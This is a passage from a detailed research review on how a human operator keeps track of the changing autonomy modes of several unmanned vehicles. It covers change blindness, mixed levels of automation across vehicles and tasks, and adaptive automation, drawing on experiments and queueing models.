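Operators are also more likely to miss a change when several icons change at once. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people watching a military map noticed a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when two others accompanied it. They noticed all three only 37% of the time. These percentages resemble Durlach's but measure something different. If people missed each of the three changes independently, they would catch all three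 about 33% of the time (0.693³), close to the observed 37%. So when a hill cuts the radio link and sends A1, A2 and A3 into Return together, the operator may well see that some have left but believe another is still searching.

An operator can notice that something has changed without knowing what. In a test described in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, participants watched a naval combat display showing eight objects, and on nearly a third of the trials they needed two or more attempts to pick out the one that had changed. A supervisor of several vehicles could similarly hear an alert and attribute it to the wrong one.

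### One aircraft and one ground robot

Parasuraman and his colleagues studied change blindness in simulated reconnaissance missions in which one operator supervised an aircraft and a ground robot. Sixteen people aged 18 to 26 each completed eight five-minute missions.

The aircraft flew a fixed route and marked possible targets. The operator had six seconds to zoom in on each one and identify it, after which it became an icon on a map. The ground robot followed a planned path but stopped seven times per mission, at a place of interest or an obstacle. At each stop its status bar flashed, and the robot waited until the operator had looked at its camera image and told it to continue or take another route. Operators also had to acknowledge radio messages addressed to them and answer questions about the mission, such as whether enemy troops were in a certain sector.

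Eight times in each mission, an icon that the operator had already identified jumped two squares across the map. The researchers had warned operators that this might happen and told them to press the space bar when they saw it. Four of the jumps coincided with a flashing status bar, and the other four happened without a flash while the operator was identifying the aircraft's targets.

Operators detected 13.3% of the jumps that coincided with a flash and 35.2% of the others. Increasing the aircraft's targets from 10 to 20 cut detection of jumps without a flash from 42.2% to 28.1%. It didn't change detection of jumps that coincided with a flash, possibly because operators already detected so few of them.

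The two kinds of jump differed in the operator's task as well as in the flash. When the robot stopped, the operator also had to turn away from the aircraft, open another view and judge an obstacle. We cannot tell from the experiment how much of the 22-point gap came from each difference. A vehicle that needs help usually causes both, so the combined effect is the relevant one for a fleet, but a designer who removes only the flash should expect a smaller gain.

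The robot's stops are the closest thing in this experiment to a change of autonomy mode, because a vehicle that had been driving itself was now standing still and waiting for instructions. Operators responded quickly to these stops, which came with an alert, taking an average of 3.8 seconds under one combination of workloads and 5.9 seconds under another. While responding, they missed almost every change that had no alert. An alert for one vehicle can therefore help cause an operator to miss a change in another.

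### What happens when the operator has less to do

Parasuraman and colleagues then tested whether taking work away from the operator would help. Another 16 people, aged 18 to 28, each flew twelve missions with 20 targets and seven robot stops. In the manual missions, they did everything themselves. In the static missions, software took over target identification after four of the eight jumps. In the adaptive missions, it took over only if the operator had detected fewer than half of the first four jumps. The operator received a message when the software was about to take over.

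The table gives the averages for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which operators rated at the end.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps detected | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Detection of jumps did not differ significantly between the three conditions before the software took over another task. The software only removed that task and never pointed out jumps, so the improvement is good evidence that operators had been missing jumps because they had too little attention to spare. Even in the best condition, they missed about four in ten jumps.

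Parasuraman and colleagues report a 112% improvement from automation and a further 54% from making it adaptive, but the averages in their paper give improvements of about 123% and 35%.

The advantage of the adaptive missions has been attributed to help that arrives only when a particular operator needs it. But the software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so the adaptive condition was almost identical to the static one. The four missions in which it didn't take over could have shifted the average by about six points at most, and the gap was 15 points. Most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps chance, so it is weak evidence for selective help. The evidence that automating the targets helps is much stronger.

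### The cost of moving between robots

The time lost in switching between tasks can also depend on how much the robots do by themselves. In *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010), participants supervised four or eight robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. They were quicker to repeat an action than to switch to a different one, and switching took longer when the robots had a high level of automation. The number of robots did not affect the time lost in each switch, so more vehicles would still mean more switches, but not necessarily slower ones.

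Robots that do more by themselves may leave the operator with more to catch up on at each return, which would explain the slower switches at a high LOA. If so, operators can leave highly automated vehicles alone for longer but take more time to return to them. Switching times alone cannot confirm this or show which mode the operator believed a robot was in.

An operator can prepare for some switches. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, model one person overseeing three self-driving cars that need a human driver at traffic circles. In the model, the operator starts paying more attention shortly before a car reaches the circle, because they need time to understand the situation before taking control. Nickerson and Skiena suggest spacing the cars so that no two are in a circle at once. This works only when the planner knows where each car will need help, so it doesn't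 work for problems like a low battery or a sudden loss of radio contact.

Nickerson and Skiena also cite other researchers who measured an average of 161 seconds per intervention in remote driving. At the rate of mode changes assumed for the valley, there is about a 66% chance that at least one of the other four vehicles changes mode during an intervention that long.

### Directing the operator's attention

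Software might help by telling the operator which vehicle needs attention. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, using a simulated search for victims inside a building. Each robot followed a planned path by itself until it got stuck or had another fault. The operator then had to drive it to its next waypoint, where it could resume by itself. As with Parasuraman's ground robot, the operator had to find out that the vehicle could no longer run alone.

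In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots for three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, so operators had to spot stuck robots from the map and camera pictures. In another, a panel showed the state of every robot: green for running by itself, yellow for a fault and white for manual control. In the remaining session, the display showed one faulty robot at a time, in the order the faults occurred, and operators could not see the next alarm until they had dealt with the current one.

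The total time per session between a robot's fault and the operator selecting that robot was 1,210 seconds without alarms, 1,120 seconds with one alarm at a time and 933 seconds with the full panel. Only the full panel was significantly better than no alarms. It was in effect a simple mode display that listed every fault, yet it cut the delay by only about 23%. Like the waiting times in Crandall and Cummings's study, the remaining delay includes time for both robots the operator had not noticed and robots that had to wait their turn.

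The number of victims found did not differ between the three arrangements, nor did the area covered or the workload that operators reported.

Lewis and colleagues then gave another 30 people eight robots with four kinds of fault, some of which took longer to fix than others. This let them test the rule from queueing theory that doing the shortest job first gets the most jobs done. They compared the full panel, one alarm at a time in order of arrival, and one alarm at a time with the quickest repair first.

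| Average per session | Full panel | Shortest repair first | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims visible but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False marks on the map | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

The shortest-first rule did not perform best, though it should have if people could switch to whichever robot the software chose without losing efficiency. Operators who saw all the alarms and chose for themselves resolved at least as many faults, but they also overlooked the most victims and reported more frustration.

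Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations. Operators may have switched less efficiently, and lost track of the situation, when the task was chosen for them and the next robot was in a distant part of the building. Or the software's order may have conflicted with their own plans, so they used it less. We cannot tell from the experiments which explanation is right, because showing a single alarm both determined the next robot and hid the condition of all the others. A display that recommended one robot while still showing every alarm would separate the effect of being told where to go from the effect of not seeing the other robots' condition. Hiding the other robots' condition is also a serious drawback for mode awareness, since an operator who deals only with the presented fault has less reason and opportunity to learn what the other robots are doing.

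The evidence on how well operators understood the situation is mixed. The experimenters timed how long people took to mark a victim after selecting the robot that could see it, as a sign of how quickly they got their bearings. With eight robots, times were shortest with the full panel. With six, times were longer with the full panel than with no alarms (17.6 seconds against 14.9), although the paper's summary table reports the opposite.

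### Two hours on watch

The missions in these experiments lasted 5 to 15 minutes, but supervisors of real aircraft may have to stay alert for hours, often with little happening. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, warn that when automation makes all the decisions, the supervisor's job becomes sustained watching, which can lead to complacency and errors.

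Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated aircraft for two hours, with a light workload of about two events a minute. In one task, students checked whether software had correctly marked enemy tanks in a picture, where friendly and enemy tanks looked very similar. In the other, they checked the software's count of green diamonds among other shapes. The software was right 86.7% of the time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest. Tank pictures expired after 20 seconds and diamond pictures after 30.

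With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. It was lowest between 90 and 105 minutes, when the drop from the opening period had an effect size of nearly 2 (0.8 counts as large). With the more reliable software, the main dip was shorter, from 60 to 90 minutes. Accuracy on the easier diamond task was erratic in the first hour but mostly close to its starting level in the second. For both tasks, the share of pictures that students never opened rose after 45 minutes, though not smoothly.

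The students reported a large loss of engagement and rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100, so overload is an unlikely explanation. The late recovery also suggests that motivation mattered. Students could see on the map that the aircraft were approaching the ends of their routes, and Wohleber et al. think this may have prompted a final burst of effort. A supervisor on a long shift with no visible end might not recover this way.

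The students also relied less on the software's advice about tanks as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired people to rely on it more. Wohleber et al. suggest that judging the advice was an extra task, which tired people dropped. Keeping track of what each vehicle's automation is doing is also an extra task, and tired supervisors may drop it too, but the researchers did not test this.

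The simulation also included events more directly related to the state of the vehicles. Sixteen times in two hours, a status light turned yellow or red and the student had 15 seconds to click on it. Software also rerouted the aircraft 20 times without involving the student. The published analysis covers only the tank and diamond tasks, so the study is evidence that attention to several aircraft fades during a long, quiet watch, but not that awareness of their modes fades at the same rate.

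### From moving icons to autonomy modes

Parasuraman's experiments found low detection rates among people who watched for icon jumps while supervising two vehicles, so these rates may not apply to a fleet.

After an icon jumps to a new position, only an operator who remembers the old position can tell that it moved. A mode label stays on the screen, however, so an operator who misses a mode change can still read the new mode later. Operators therefore more often notice a missed mode change late than never, and how late depends on how soon they look at the vehicle again.

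Other differences make the experiments easier than real supervision. The operators knew that icons might jump, and eight jumped in five minutes. At the rate assumed for the valley, five vehicles would produce about two and a half mode changes in the same time. People tend to respond less reliably to rare signals. In the second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, operators acknowledged 86.9% of their radio calls when most calls were for them, and 65.3% when only four in 20 were. Operators also only had to press a key when an icon jumped, and mode awareness requires much more than that.

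However, the icons were targets, and a supervisor may watch their own vehicles more closely. A designer can also make a mode change easier to see than a jump. The students in Durlach and Chen's study noticed nearly every colour change when they had no other task.

In *Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control*, people made more errors when they monitored two aircraft than when they monitored one. Five vehicles produce more alerts and more windows that open and close than two do, and each of these can hide a change elsewhere. Operators will therefore probably miss more changes with five vehicles than with two, but the experiments with icons do not show how many more.

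With five vehicles, the earlier model gave an average of 0.39 vehicles with an unseen change if the operator noticed no changes between visits. If the operator notices a fraction p of changes as they happen, the average falls to roughly (1 − p) × 0.39.

| Share of changes noticed at once | Where the figure comes from | Average number of vehicles with an unseen change |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | Icon jumps during a flash | 0.34 |
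| 35.2% | Icon jumps without a flash | 0.26 |
| 90% | Message counter, with no other task | 0.04 |

The averages in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost nine. An operator who noticed mode changes as poorly as icons would be wrong about at least one vehicle's mode for much of the mission. One who noticed them as well as an undistracted student noticed the message counter would seldom be wrong. A busy operator probably falls between the two, and is least likely to notice a change when another vehicle needs help.

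## Do mixed autonomy levels and mixed vehicle types make errors more likely?

An operator who notices every change can still make mistakes if the vehicles work by different rules. In the valley, an aircraft whose route is blocked waits for approval, while a ground robot starts its detour after 20 seconds. If such differences cause errors, a team whose vehicles all work at the same level of automation (LOA) should be easier to supervise than a mixed one.

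The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Gloria Calhoun, Heath Ruff, Mark Draper and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, most of them published between 2009 and 2011. The researchers found that the level of automation of one task affected performance in another, an effect called automation-level transference. They measured speed and accuracy, so any conclusions about mode awareness are inferred.

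### Assigning the work, then planning the routes

The operators supervised several simulated aircraft in a program called Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA), which lets an experimenter set the LOA of each task separately. From time to time the mission gained new places to photograph. The operator first assigned these among the aircraft and then changed the routes to fit. At the low LOA the operator made most of the selections by hand, and at the high LOA the software carried out many of the steps. The two tasks could therefore combine in four ways:

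| | Routing at the low LOA | Routing at the high LOA |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment at the low LOA | Similar | Mixed |
| Assignment at the high LOA | Mixed | Similar |

In the experiment published in 2009, people finished both the assignment and the routing faster, on average, when the two tasks had similar LOAs. Each task ran at the low LOA in one similar and one mixed combination, and likewise at the high LOA. If each level had only added or saved a fixed amount of time, the similar and mixed averages would have been equal, so the difference must come from how the two levels combined.

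A slower average for the mixed combinations does not mean that both were slow. Suppose a task took 40 seconds with both tasks at the low LOA, 35 seconds in either mixed combination and 20 seconds with both at the high LOA. The similar combinations would average 30 seconds and the mixed ones 35, even though either mixed combination was faster than the fully low one. The difference would then come from the unusually good result with both tasks at the high LOA. A mixed combination slower than both similar ones would be much better evidence that mixing itself does harm. Ruff and Calhoun, who summarise the series, give the direction of the differences but not their size, and they do not report the four combinations separately.

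The levels also affected a third task, checking photographs, which came up most often in the mission. Ruff and Calhoun think high automation of the other work probably left people more time to follow the mission and deal with photographs promptly, an explanation that doesn't involve confusion about modes.

The participants had reported fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. They expected a stronger effect because automation can make more difference to a busy person. Performance on several tasks was again better with similar levels of automation. This time the researchers interpreted the result as evidence of mode errors. Ruff and Calhoun warn designers that many small adjustments to the level of automation within a mission could reduce operators' mode awareness so much that they cancel the benefit of automating at all.

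A further experiment varied the reliability of the software for both tasks, whereas the earlier ones had varied it only for routing. It also made routing harder by requiring people to inspect each route on the map instead of just confirming its parameters. The level of autonomy for one task again affected performance on others. The series therefore gives fairly consistent evidence for transference, though it all comes from one group of researchers and one simulation.

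### Were the operators confused about the mode?

Mode error is a plausible explanation. Someone who has just assigned every photograph by hand may expect to draw the routes by hand too. If the software has already planned them, that person may waste time editing a route that only needed approval. In the opposite combination, the person may waste time waiting for a route that the software will never propose.

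But a slow or wrong response can have other causes. Plum and Shi (2025) make this argument about cars with driving automation in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*. Mode awareness is a state of mind, so a researcher can only infer it from something observable, usually what the driver does. In their example, a driver answers a text message while using a system that still requires full attention to the road. The driver may believe the car has taken over the driving, or may know it has not and have decided that the message matters more. The behavior is the same in both cases, but only the first is a mode error.

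Appropriate behaviour doesn't prove that a driver knows the mode either, because a driver who is wrong about it may do the right thing by chance or because the display guides them to it. In Plum and Shi's diagram of how behaviour arises, mode awareness is only one path to appropriate behaviour, and mode confusion only one path to inappropriate behaviour. Trust, workload, distraction and willingness to take risks can account for the others.

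Plum and Shi write about one driver in one car, but the same problem appears in the ALOA experiments. The first experiment compared three LOAs for routing with one and with three aircraft. People took longer at high automation because they understood that the software was sometimes wrong and checked its advice. A score for speed alone would have made them look confused.

Misplaced trust may also cause errors. In the busier experiment, people appeared to become complacent at the high LOA, for instance by missing a routing error that followed a run of correct routes. Someone who accepts a bad route in this way may know exactly what the software does and what it leaves to them. Their mistake is overestimating the software's reliability, which a clearer mode label would not prevent.

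People may also need time to change how they work, even when they know they have to. Switching between choosing everything by hand and inspecting a finished proposal takes some adjustment in either direction. In the capture-the-flag simulation described earlier, people switched between tasks more slowly when the robots had more automation, which could happen even if they knew each robot's mode. Such a delay would lead to better performance when autonomy levels are similar, as the Air Force researchers found.

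An invented example shows how much the inference depends on how common confusion is. Suppose people who are wrong about the LOA respond badly 80% of the time, and people who are right about it respond badly 15% of the time for other reasons.

| Share of tasks in which the person is wrong about the LOA | Share of all responses that are bad | Share of bad responses that come from a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
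| 5% | 18% | 22% |
| 20% | 28% | 57% |

In the first row, more than three quarters of the bad responses come from people who knew the LOA. A researcher who counted every bad response as a mode error would report more than three times the true rate. Plum and Shi suggest that researchers could estimate such probabilities, and they recommend combining several measures so that one measure can rule out explanations that another leaves open.

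In another ALOA experiment, 12 participants also filled in questionnaires about personality, control of attention and trust. Performance followed the earlier pattern, and performance on four of the task types correlated with at least one of the personal measures. People who scored high on the trait labelled "Emotion" were more accurate at routing whatever its LOA, but more accurate at assignment only when its LOA was high. With 12 people and so many measures, some of these links are probably due to chance. If they are real, how much a combination of levels harms performance depends on the operator as well as on how similar the levels are.

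The experiments are good evidence that combinations of autonomy levels matter, but only suggestive evidence of why. A record of what people did would have helped to distinguish someone trying to draw a route that the software had already planned from someone studying the finished route for a long time, even if both took 30 seconds.

Plum and Shi also use another research group's distinction between general knowledge of each mode and knowledge of which mode is active now. The ALOA scores don't show which kind was missing. This matters because training improves general knowledge of the modes, while a better display mainly improves knowledge of the active one.

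### What makes two levels equal?

To compare similar levels with mixed levels, a researcher must be able to tell when two different tasks are at the same level. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether software that offers alternative work assignments is at the same level as software that offers alternative routes. They also ask whether mixing intermediate levels that are close together would cause less trouble than mixing levels that are far apart.

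The usual autonomy scales are not enough to answer this question. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale from Parasuraman and colleagues. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests only one at level 4. Level 5 is management by consent, level 6 is management by exception, and at level 10 the computer ignores the operator. The scale ranks how much say the operator has in a decision, but it does not measure how much work remains, which depends on the task.

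Suppose four new places need photographs and three aircraft are available. Any aircraft can photograph any place, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible assignments. Software at level 3 might cut these to three, leaving the operator to compare three short lists. For routing, software at the same level might offer three routes for each aircraft, leaving the operator to trace nine lines across a map, looking for bad weather and closed airspace. Both tasks are at level 3, but they demand different amounts and kinds of attention.

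Management by exception has a similar problem, because 20 seconds may be enough time to read a list but far too little to inspect a long route. An operator who runs out of time loses the chance to refuse, so in practice the routing task is closer to level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator.

In the ALOA series, for example, the researchers began requiring people to inspect routes on the map, when previously they had only needed to confirm parameters. This changed what supervision involved without necessarily changing how much the software decided, so it is hard to say whether the new routing task still "matched" the assignment task.

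There are at least two other ways to define similarity. One would compare the operator's actions, so that two tasks match if both end with a click to approve. Another would compare what happens if the operator does nothing. The second is probably more useful to an operator of several vehicles, because a false belief about what happens by default can let a ground robot drive off on an unchecked detour. Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale, but doing nothing has opposite results at each. If this is right, small differences between levels could be as dangerous as large ones, but no experiment in the series tested this.

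### When every aircraft has the same level

Earlier work gave all the aircraft the same level, so it can be compared with studies of mixed levels. In a 2002 study, Ruff and two colleagues had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft at three LOAs: manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Management by consent had some performance advantages over the other two. Chen and colleagues cite the study to support the point that, in many cases, the more manual operation a system requires, the fewer vehicles a person can supervise effectively.

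So a uniform team's performance varies with its autonomy level, and the highest level is not necessarily the best. Participants in the first ALOA experiment also lost time at high automation because they checked the software's routes. Chen and colleagues describe other problems found by Manzey and colleagues, who studied supervision with an aid that was occasionally wrong. About half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and people who had worked with the most automated version did worse when they had to return to manual work.

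A designer who applies the transference experiments to a fleet might save the operator some adjustment by matching autonomy levels, but still has to choose which level to use. Raising every task to the level of the most automated one could make complacency worse. Lowering them all would keep the operator involved but reduce the number of vehicles one person can handle.

The 2002 study cannot show what harm mixing does, because no participant worked with a mixture. The same is true of *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2020), whose team also included Calhoun and Ruff. It varied the LOA between its 101 student participants. This design shows how each level works by itself and avoids carry-over from one level to the next, but a study of mixing has to look for that carry-over.

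### Aircraft, boats and radio relays in one team

Vehicle types differ in how long they can run alone and how long they need the operator when the operator returns. These differences can help or hurt even if the operator always knows every vehicle's mode. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) explored this with a computer simulation that had no human participants. The simulation represented the operator as the only server in a queue, helping one waiting vehicle at a time.

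Each vehicle has its own neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). The simulated operator returns to a vehicle after

L × NT + (U − 0.5)² × NT

where L stands for the operator's strategy and U for the share of time the operator is busy. With L = 1 the operator plans to return just as the vehicle needs help. With L = 0.75 or 0.5 the operator returns early, as a cautious person might.

The second term stands for lost situation awareness. It is zero when the operator is busy half the time and grows as the operator becomes overloaded or idle. For an operator who is busy all the time, it adds a quarter of the vehicle's neglect time (NT), which is 7.5 seconds for an NT of 30 seconds and 30 seconds for an NT of 120 seconds. Nehme and Cummings reason that operators more easily overlook vehicles they visit less often. The formula is an assumption inspired by an old psychological law about arousal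 and performance, and they had not yet tested it with people.

The simulation also lengthens an interaction if the operator arrives late, or if the previous vehicle was of another type or had another kind of task. A delay from mixing is therefore built into the simulation. Its results can show when other effects outweigh that delay, but they aren't evidence that it exists.

Nehme and Cummings compared four teams of three vehicles, all with an average IT of 10 seconds. The uniform team had three aircraft that photographed the surface. The second team replaced one aircraft with an unmanned boat, which needed attention more often because an enemy might detect it more easily. In the third, one aircraft relayed radio messages instead of taking photographs, a task that needs little supervision. The fourth had a boat, a photographing aircraft and a relay aircraft. The percentages below are this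 report's own calculations. Each is the sum of IT / (IT + time between visits) for a team and leaves out waiting and switching.

| Team | Neglect times | Operator's time needed, visits when due | Operator's time needed, visits twice as early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three photographing aircraft | 60, 60, 60 s | 43% | 75% |
| Boat and two photographing aircraft | 30, 60, 60 s | 54% | 90% |
| Relay and two photographing aircraft | 60, 60, 120 s | 36% | 64% |
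| Boat, photographing aircraft and relay | 30, 60, 120 s | 47% | 79% |

In the simulation, the team with a boat kept the operator busier than the uniform team did and performed worse. The team with a relay aircraft kept the operator less busy. When the operator visited vehicles only when they were due, the relay team's performance did not differ clearly from the uniform team's, because the time saved was not enough to outweigh the harm from switching. When the operator visited early, the relay team did better than the uniform one. This is consistent with a rough estimate that the relay saves about 7 percentage points of the operator's time when visits are made only when due and 11 when they are made early.

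A mixed team can therefore outperform a uniform one if the vehicle that makes it mixed needs less attention than the one it replaces, and if the operator is busy enough for the saving to matter. Nehme and Cummings conclude that the team's average neglect time is the deciding factor, but this needs care. Their most varied team did worse than the uniform team, and they blame switching because they say both teams had an average neglect time of 60 seconds. However, the values they list for the varied team are 30, 60 and 120 seconds, which average 70.

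So the most varied team had a longer average NT and still kept the operator busier. This is partly because a vehicle with half the neglect time needs almost twice as many visits, while doubling the neglect time saves fewer visits than halving it adds. The boat raises the share of the operator's time from 14% to 25%, and the relay lowers it only from 14% to 8%. Designers should add up the shares rather than average the neglect times. Time lost in switching between vehicles would add to the workload, but it isn't needed to explain the increase here.

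The simulated operator either served vehicles in order of arrival or took the most important one first. Taking the most important one first increased the operator's workload by less than one percentage point and did not significantly change performance. With only three vehicles, at most two others can be waiting ahead of the important one, so there is little to gain from serving it first. The result might differ for larger teams.

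The score in this simulation weights each vehicle by its importance, and Nehme and Cummings gave the relay aircraft the lowest weight. If a mission depended on the relay's radio link, leaving the relay unattended for too long would do far more harm, and that team's advantage might disappear.

A team can perform well while its operator has a less accurate picture of the modes. At the earlier rate of one mode change per vehicle every ten minutes, with no alerts and with visits made when they are due, an average of 0.17 vehicles in the uniform team have an unseen change at any moment. The average is 0.21 in the team with the relay, about a quarter more, because the operator returns to the relay only every 130 seconds. The relay's long neglect time reduces the work of supervising it but leaves the operator with older information about its mode. If that mode rarely matters, nobody will notice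 that the information is out of date until the mode does matter.

### Experiments with people and mixed teams

In *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2008), Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues used an experiment with human operators to validate a similar simulation model, then predicted how operators would perform with various mixed teams. For the doctoral thesis *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2009), Nehme also built an online test in which one person supervises a mixed team on surveillance missions.

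The test has two kinds of aircraft and one kind of underwater vehicle. One kind of aircraft covers broad areas from high altitude, and the other watches individual targets and collects video. Operators assign vehicles to areas of interest, change their paths and avoid threats, while software does the basic navigation for every type. Automating navigation for every type is sensible in a study of workload, but it means the types share much of their automation, so a person can do well without having to remember which ones navigate by themselves.

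Nehme used the improved model to look for design changes, and it predicted that some of them could cut vehicles' average waiting time by 30%. He implemented some of the recommended changes and confirmed their predicted benefit in further experiments, so the model is supported by more than simulation.

The model also predicted a longer average wait when the vehicles' service times, meaning the time each needs from the operator, differed by more than 40%. One long job delays every vehicle behind it. In queueing theory, when requests arrive at random, the average wait in the queue is proportional to 1 + C², where C is the standard deviation of the service time divided by its mean. If every visit takes 10 seconds, C is zero. If half the visits take 5 seconds and half take 15, the mean is still 10, but C² is 0.25 and the average wait is 25% longer. A team of a few vehicles does not follow this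 formula exactly, since a vehicle that is already waiting cannot send another request, but uneven service times still lengthen the average wait.

Waiting can reduce mode awareness because a vehicle in the queue may change mode again before the operator reaches it. For example, an aircraft waiting for a new route can run low on power and turn for home while the operator still expects to reroute it.

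However, neither the model nor its measures can detect a mistaken belief about a mode. Nehme defines a team as mixed if at least one type of event arises at different intervals for different vehicles or takes different amounts of time to handle. Two vehicles could produce requests at the same rate and need the same time for each, yet one could treat silence as a refusal and the other as approval. The model would count them as identical, even though an operator could easily confuse them.

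### Vehicles at different levels at the same time

A direct test would have people supervise the same fleet twice, once with every vehicle at the same autonomy level and once with the levels mixed, and ask them what each vehicle was doing and would do next. No published experiment seems to have done this, including work from 2024 to 2026.

The closest evidence is the older test by Crandall and colleagues, in which some three-robot teams mixed two interaction schemes. Those operators supervised vehicles at different autonomy levels at the same time, but the researchers did not ask what they believed about the robots. Parasuraman's missions mixed vehicle types by pairing an aircraft with a ground robot, but they had no comparison team of two aircraft or two ground robots, so it is unclear whether the mixture caused people to miss changes.

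Mixing levels across vehicles could have a larger effect than the one seen in the ALOA experiments. If two tasks can each be set to one of two levels, an operator whose aircraft all follow the same rules has to remember which of four combinations applies. If each of five vehicles can have its own combination, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possibilities, and the operator has to recall the right combination each time they turn to a vehicle.

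The effect could also be smaller when the vehicles differ. In the ALOA experiments, the operator switched directly between tasks for the same group of aircraft, so no change of vehicle signalled the change of rules. A boat and an aircraft look different, move differently and appear in different places on the map, so seeing the vehicle can remind the operator which rules apply. Nehme and Cummings note that operators can simplify their work by mentally grouping vehicles with similar abilities or tasks. If all the boats work by consent and all the aircraft by exception, the operator has only two rules to remember, however many vehicles there are. Identical aircraft at different autonomy levels would offer no such help and are probably the worst case.

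The least disruptive precaution may be to standardize only what the vehicles do when the operator does nothing. In the valley, the ground robots could wait for approval of a detour, as the aircraft already do. The operator needs 70 seconds to check all five vehicles, so a robot that meets an obstacle at a random point in that round would wait 35 seconds on average, 15 seconds longer than under the present rule. With one detour every five minutes, the extra wait would take up about 5% of each robot's working time. With an obstacle every minute, it would take up about a quarter, and the operator would have to weigh that loss against the chance of a robot getting stuck in soft ground on an unchecked route.

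## Does it matter who changes the mode?

A fleet's levels of automation (LOAs) can change during a mission, and designers must decide who may change them. Suppose the three aircraft in the valley send back more photographs than the operator can check. Under adaptable automation, the operator decides whether to hand the checking to software. Under adaptive automation, the software takes over when it detects that the operator is falling behind. Under mixed-initiative control, either may make the change.

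| Arrangement | How the operator learns of a change | What it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | By making it | Time to see the need, choose a level and enter it |
| Adaptive | From a message, or by looking at the display | Time to read the message and adjust to the new level |
| Mixed initiative | Either way, depending on who acted | Both costs, plus any time spent reversing the software's changes |

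*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a trade-off between adaptive and adaptable automation. Adaptive automation makes changes itself, which makes it harder for operators to predict, while adaptable automation leaves the changes to operators, which gives them more work. An unpredictable system can also create work, so adaptive automation may add to the load it is meant to reduce.

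Most experiments on this question measured speed, accuracy and workload, so any conclusions about mode awareness have to be inferred. Two came closer to measuring it directly. In one, researchers measured how long robots stood still before people dealt with them, and in the other, a researcher asked people whether the software's actions had surprised them.

### How software decides that an operator needs help

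The Air Force group that found automation-level transference also tested adaptive automation in its ALOA simulator. Only one task, checking photographs, could change level. As Miller (2013) explains in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, operators had 20 seconds to count the green diamonds in each picture. At the low level, they chose from eight answers. At the medium level, the software's choice was highlighted among the same eight. At the high level, they saw only the software's answer and could accept or reject it. If they did nothing, the software entered it when time ran out. The software was right 80% of the time.

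To decide when to change the level, the software timed the operator on five kinds of task and compared each time with an expected range, such as 10 to 13 seconds for a photograph. A tally started at 2, and each slow response added a point while each fast one subtracted a point. The level rose when the tally reached 5 and fell when it reached 0, and the tally reset to 2 after each change.

This method reacts slowly. An operator doing well at the low level has a tally of 0, because the level can fall no further, and gets help only once slow responses outnumber fast ones by five. Miller's trials had 74 timed tasks in 15 minutes, or about one every 12 seconds. If the tasks were evenly spaced, an operator who suddenly became overloaded would wait about a minute for help, and the difficulty might have passed by then. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can lag by tens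 of seconds to many minutes, which may make them impractical on real missions. Physiological measures could respond faster, but nobody had reliably shown that they suit rugged field use.

The tally can also be misleading. Miller reports that many people in earlier experiments neglected their most important task, the photographs, and quickly finished easier jobs that often needed a single click. Their tally stayed low, so the software gave them no help with the photographs.

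### Did the timing of the help matter?

In the first of these experiments, people did better on the photographs and on other tasks when the level changed with their performance than when it stayed fixed. They also preferred the changing level and felt it reduced their workload. But the level rose more often than it fell, and Ruff and Calhoun report that the software tended to keep people at a high level, where complacency is more likely. The researchers then made it easier for the software to lower the level than to raise it. People were again faster and more accurate on the photographs than with a fixed level, and they stayed at lower levels.

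These comparisons show that a changing level can work better than a fixed one, but they don't show that the software changed it at the right moments. A change at any time might help by making people pay more attention. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, by Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), describes a test of this with 24 people. For one group, the level depended on performance, under the rule that favoured lower levels. For the other, it changed with elapsed time, at a frequency taken from an earlier experiment.

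The two groups' performance did not differ significantly, but with about 12 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The level also changed significantly more often in the group whose performance controlled it, so the groups differed in the number of changes as well as their timing. Ruff and colleagues recommend a "yoked" design, in which each person in one group receives exactly the changes that a partner in the other group triggered. The number of changes would then be equal, and only their connection to the person's own performance would differ.

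The Army-supported experiment with icon jumps, described earlier, raised a similar doubt. There is therefore stronger evidence that extra automation helps a busy operator than that software can choose the right moment to add it.

### Frequent changes that people could follow

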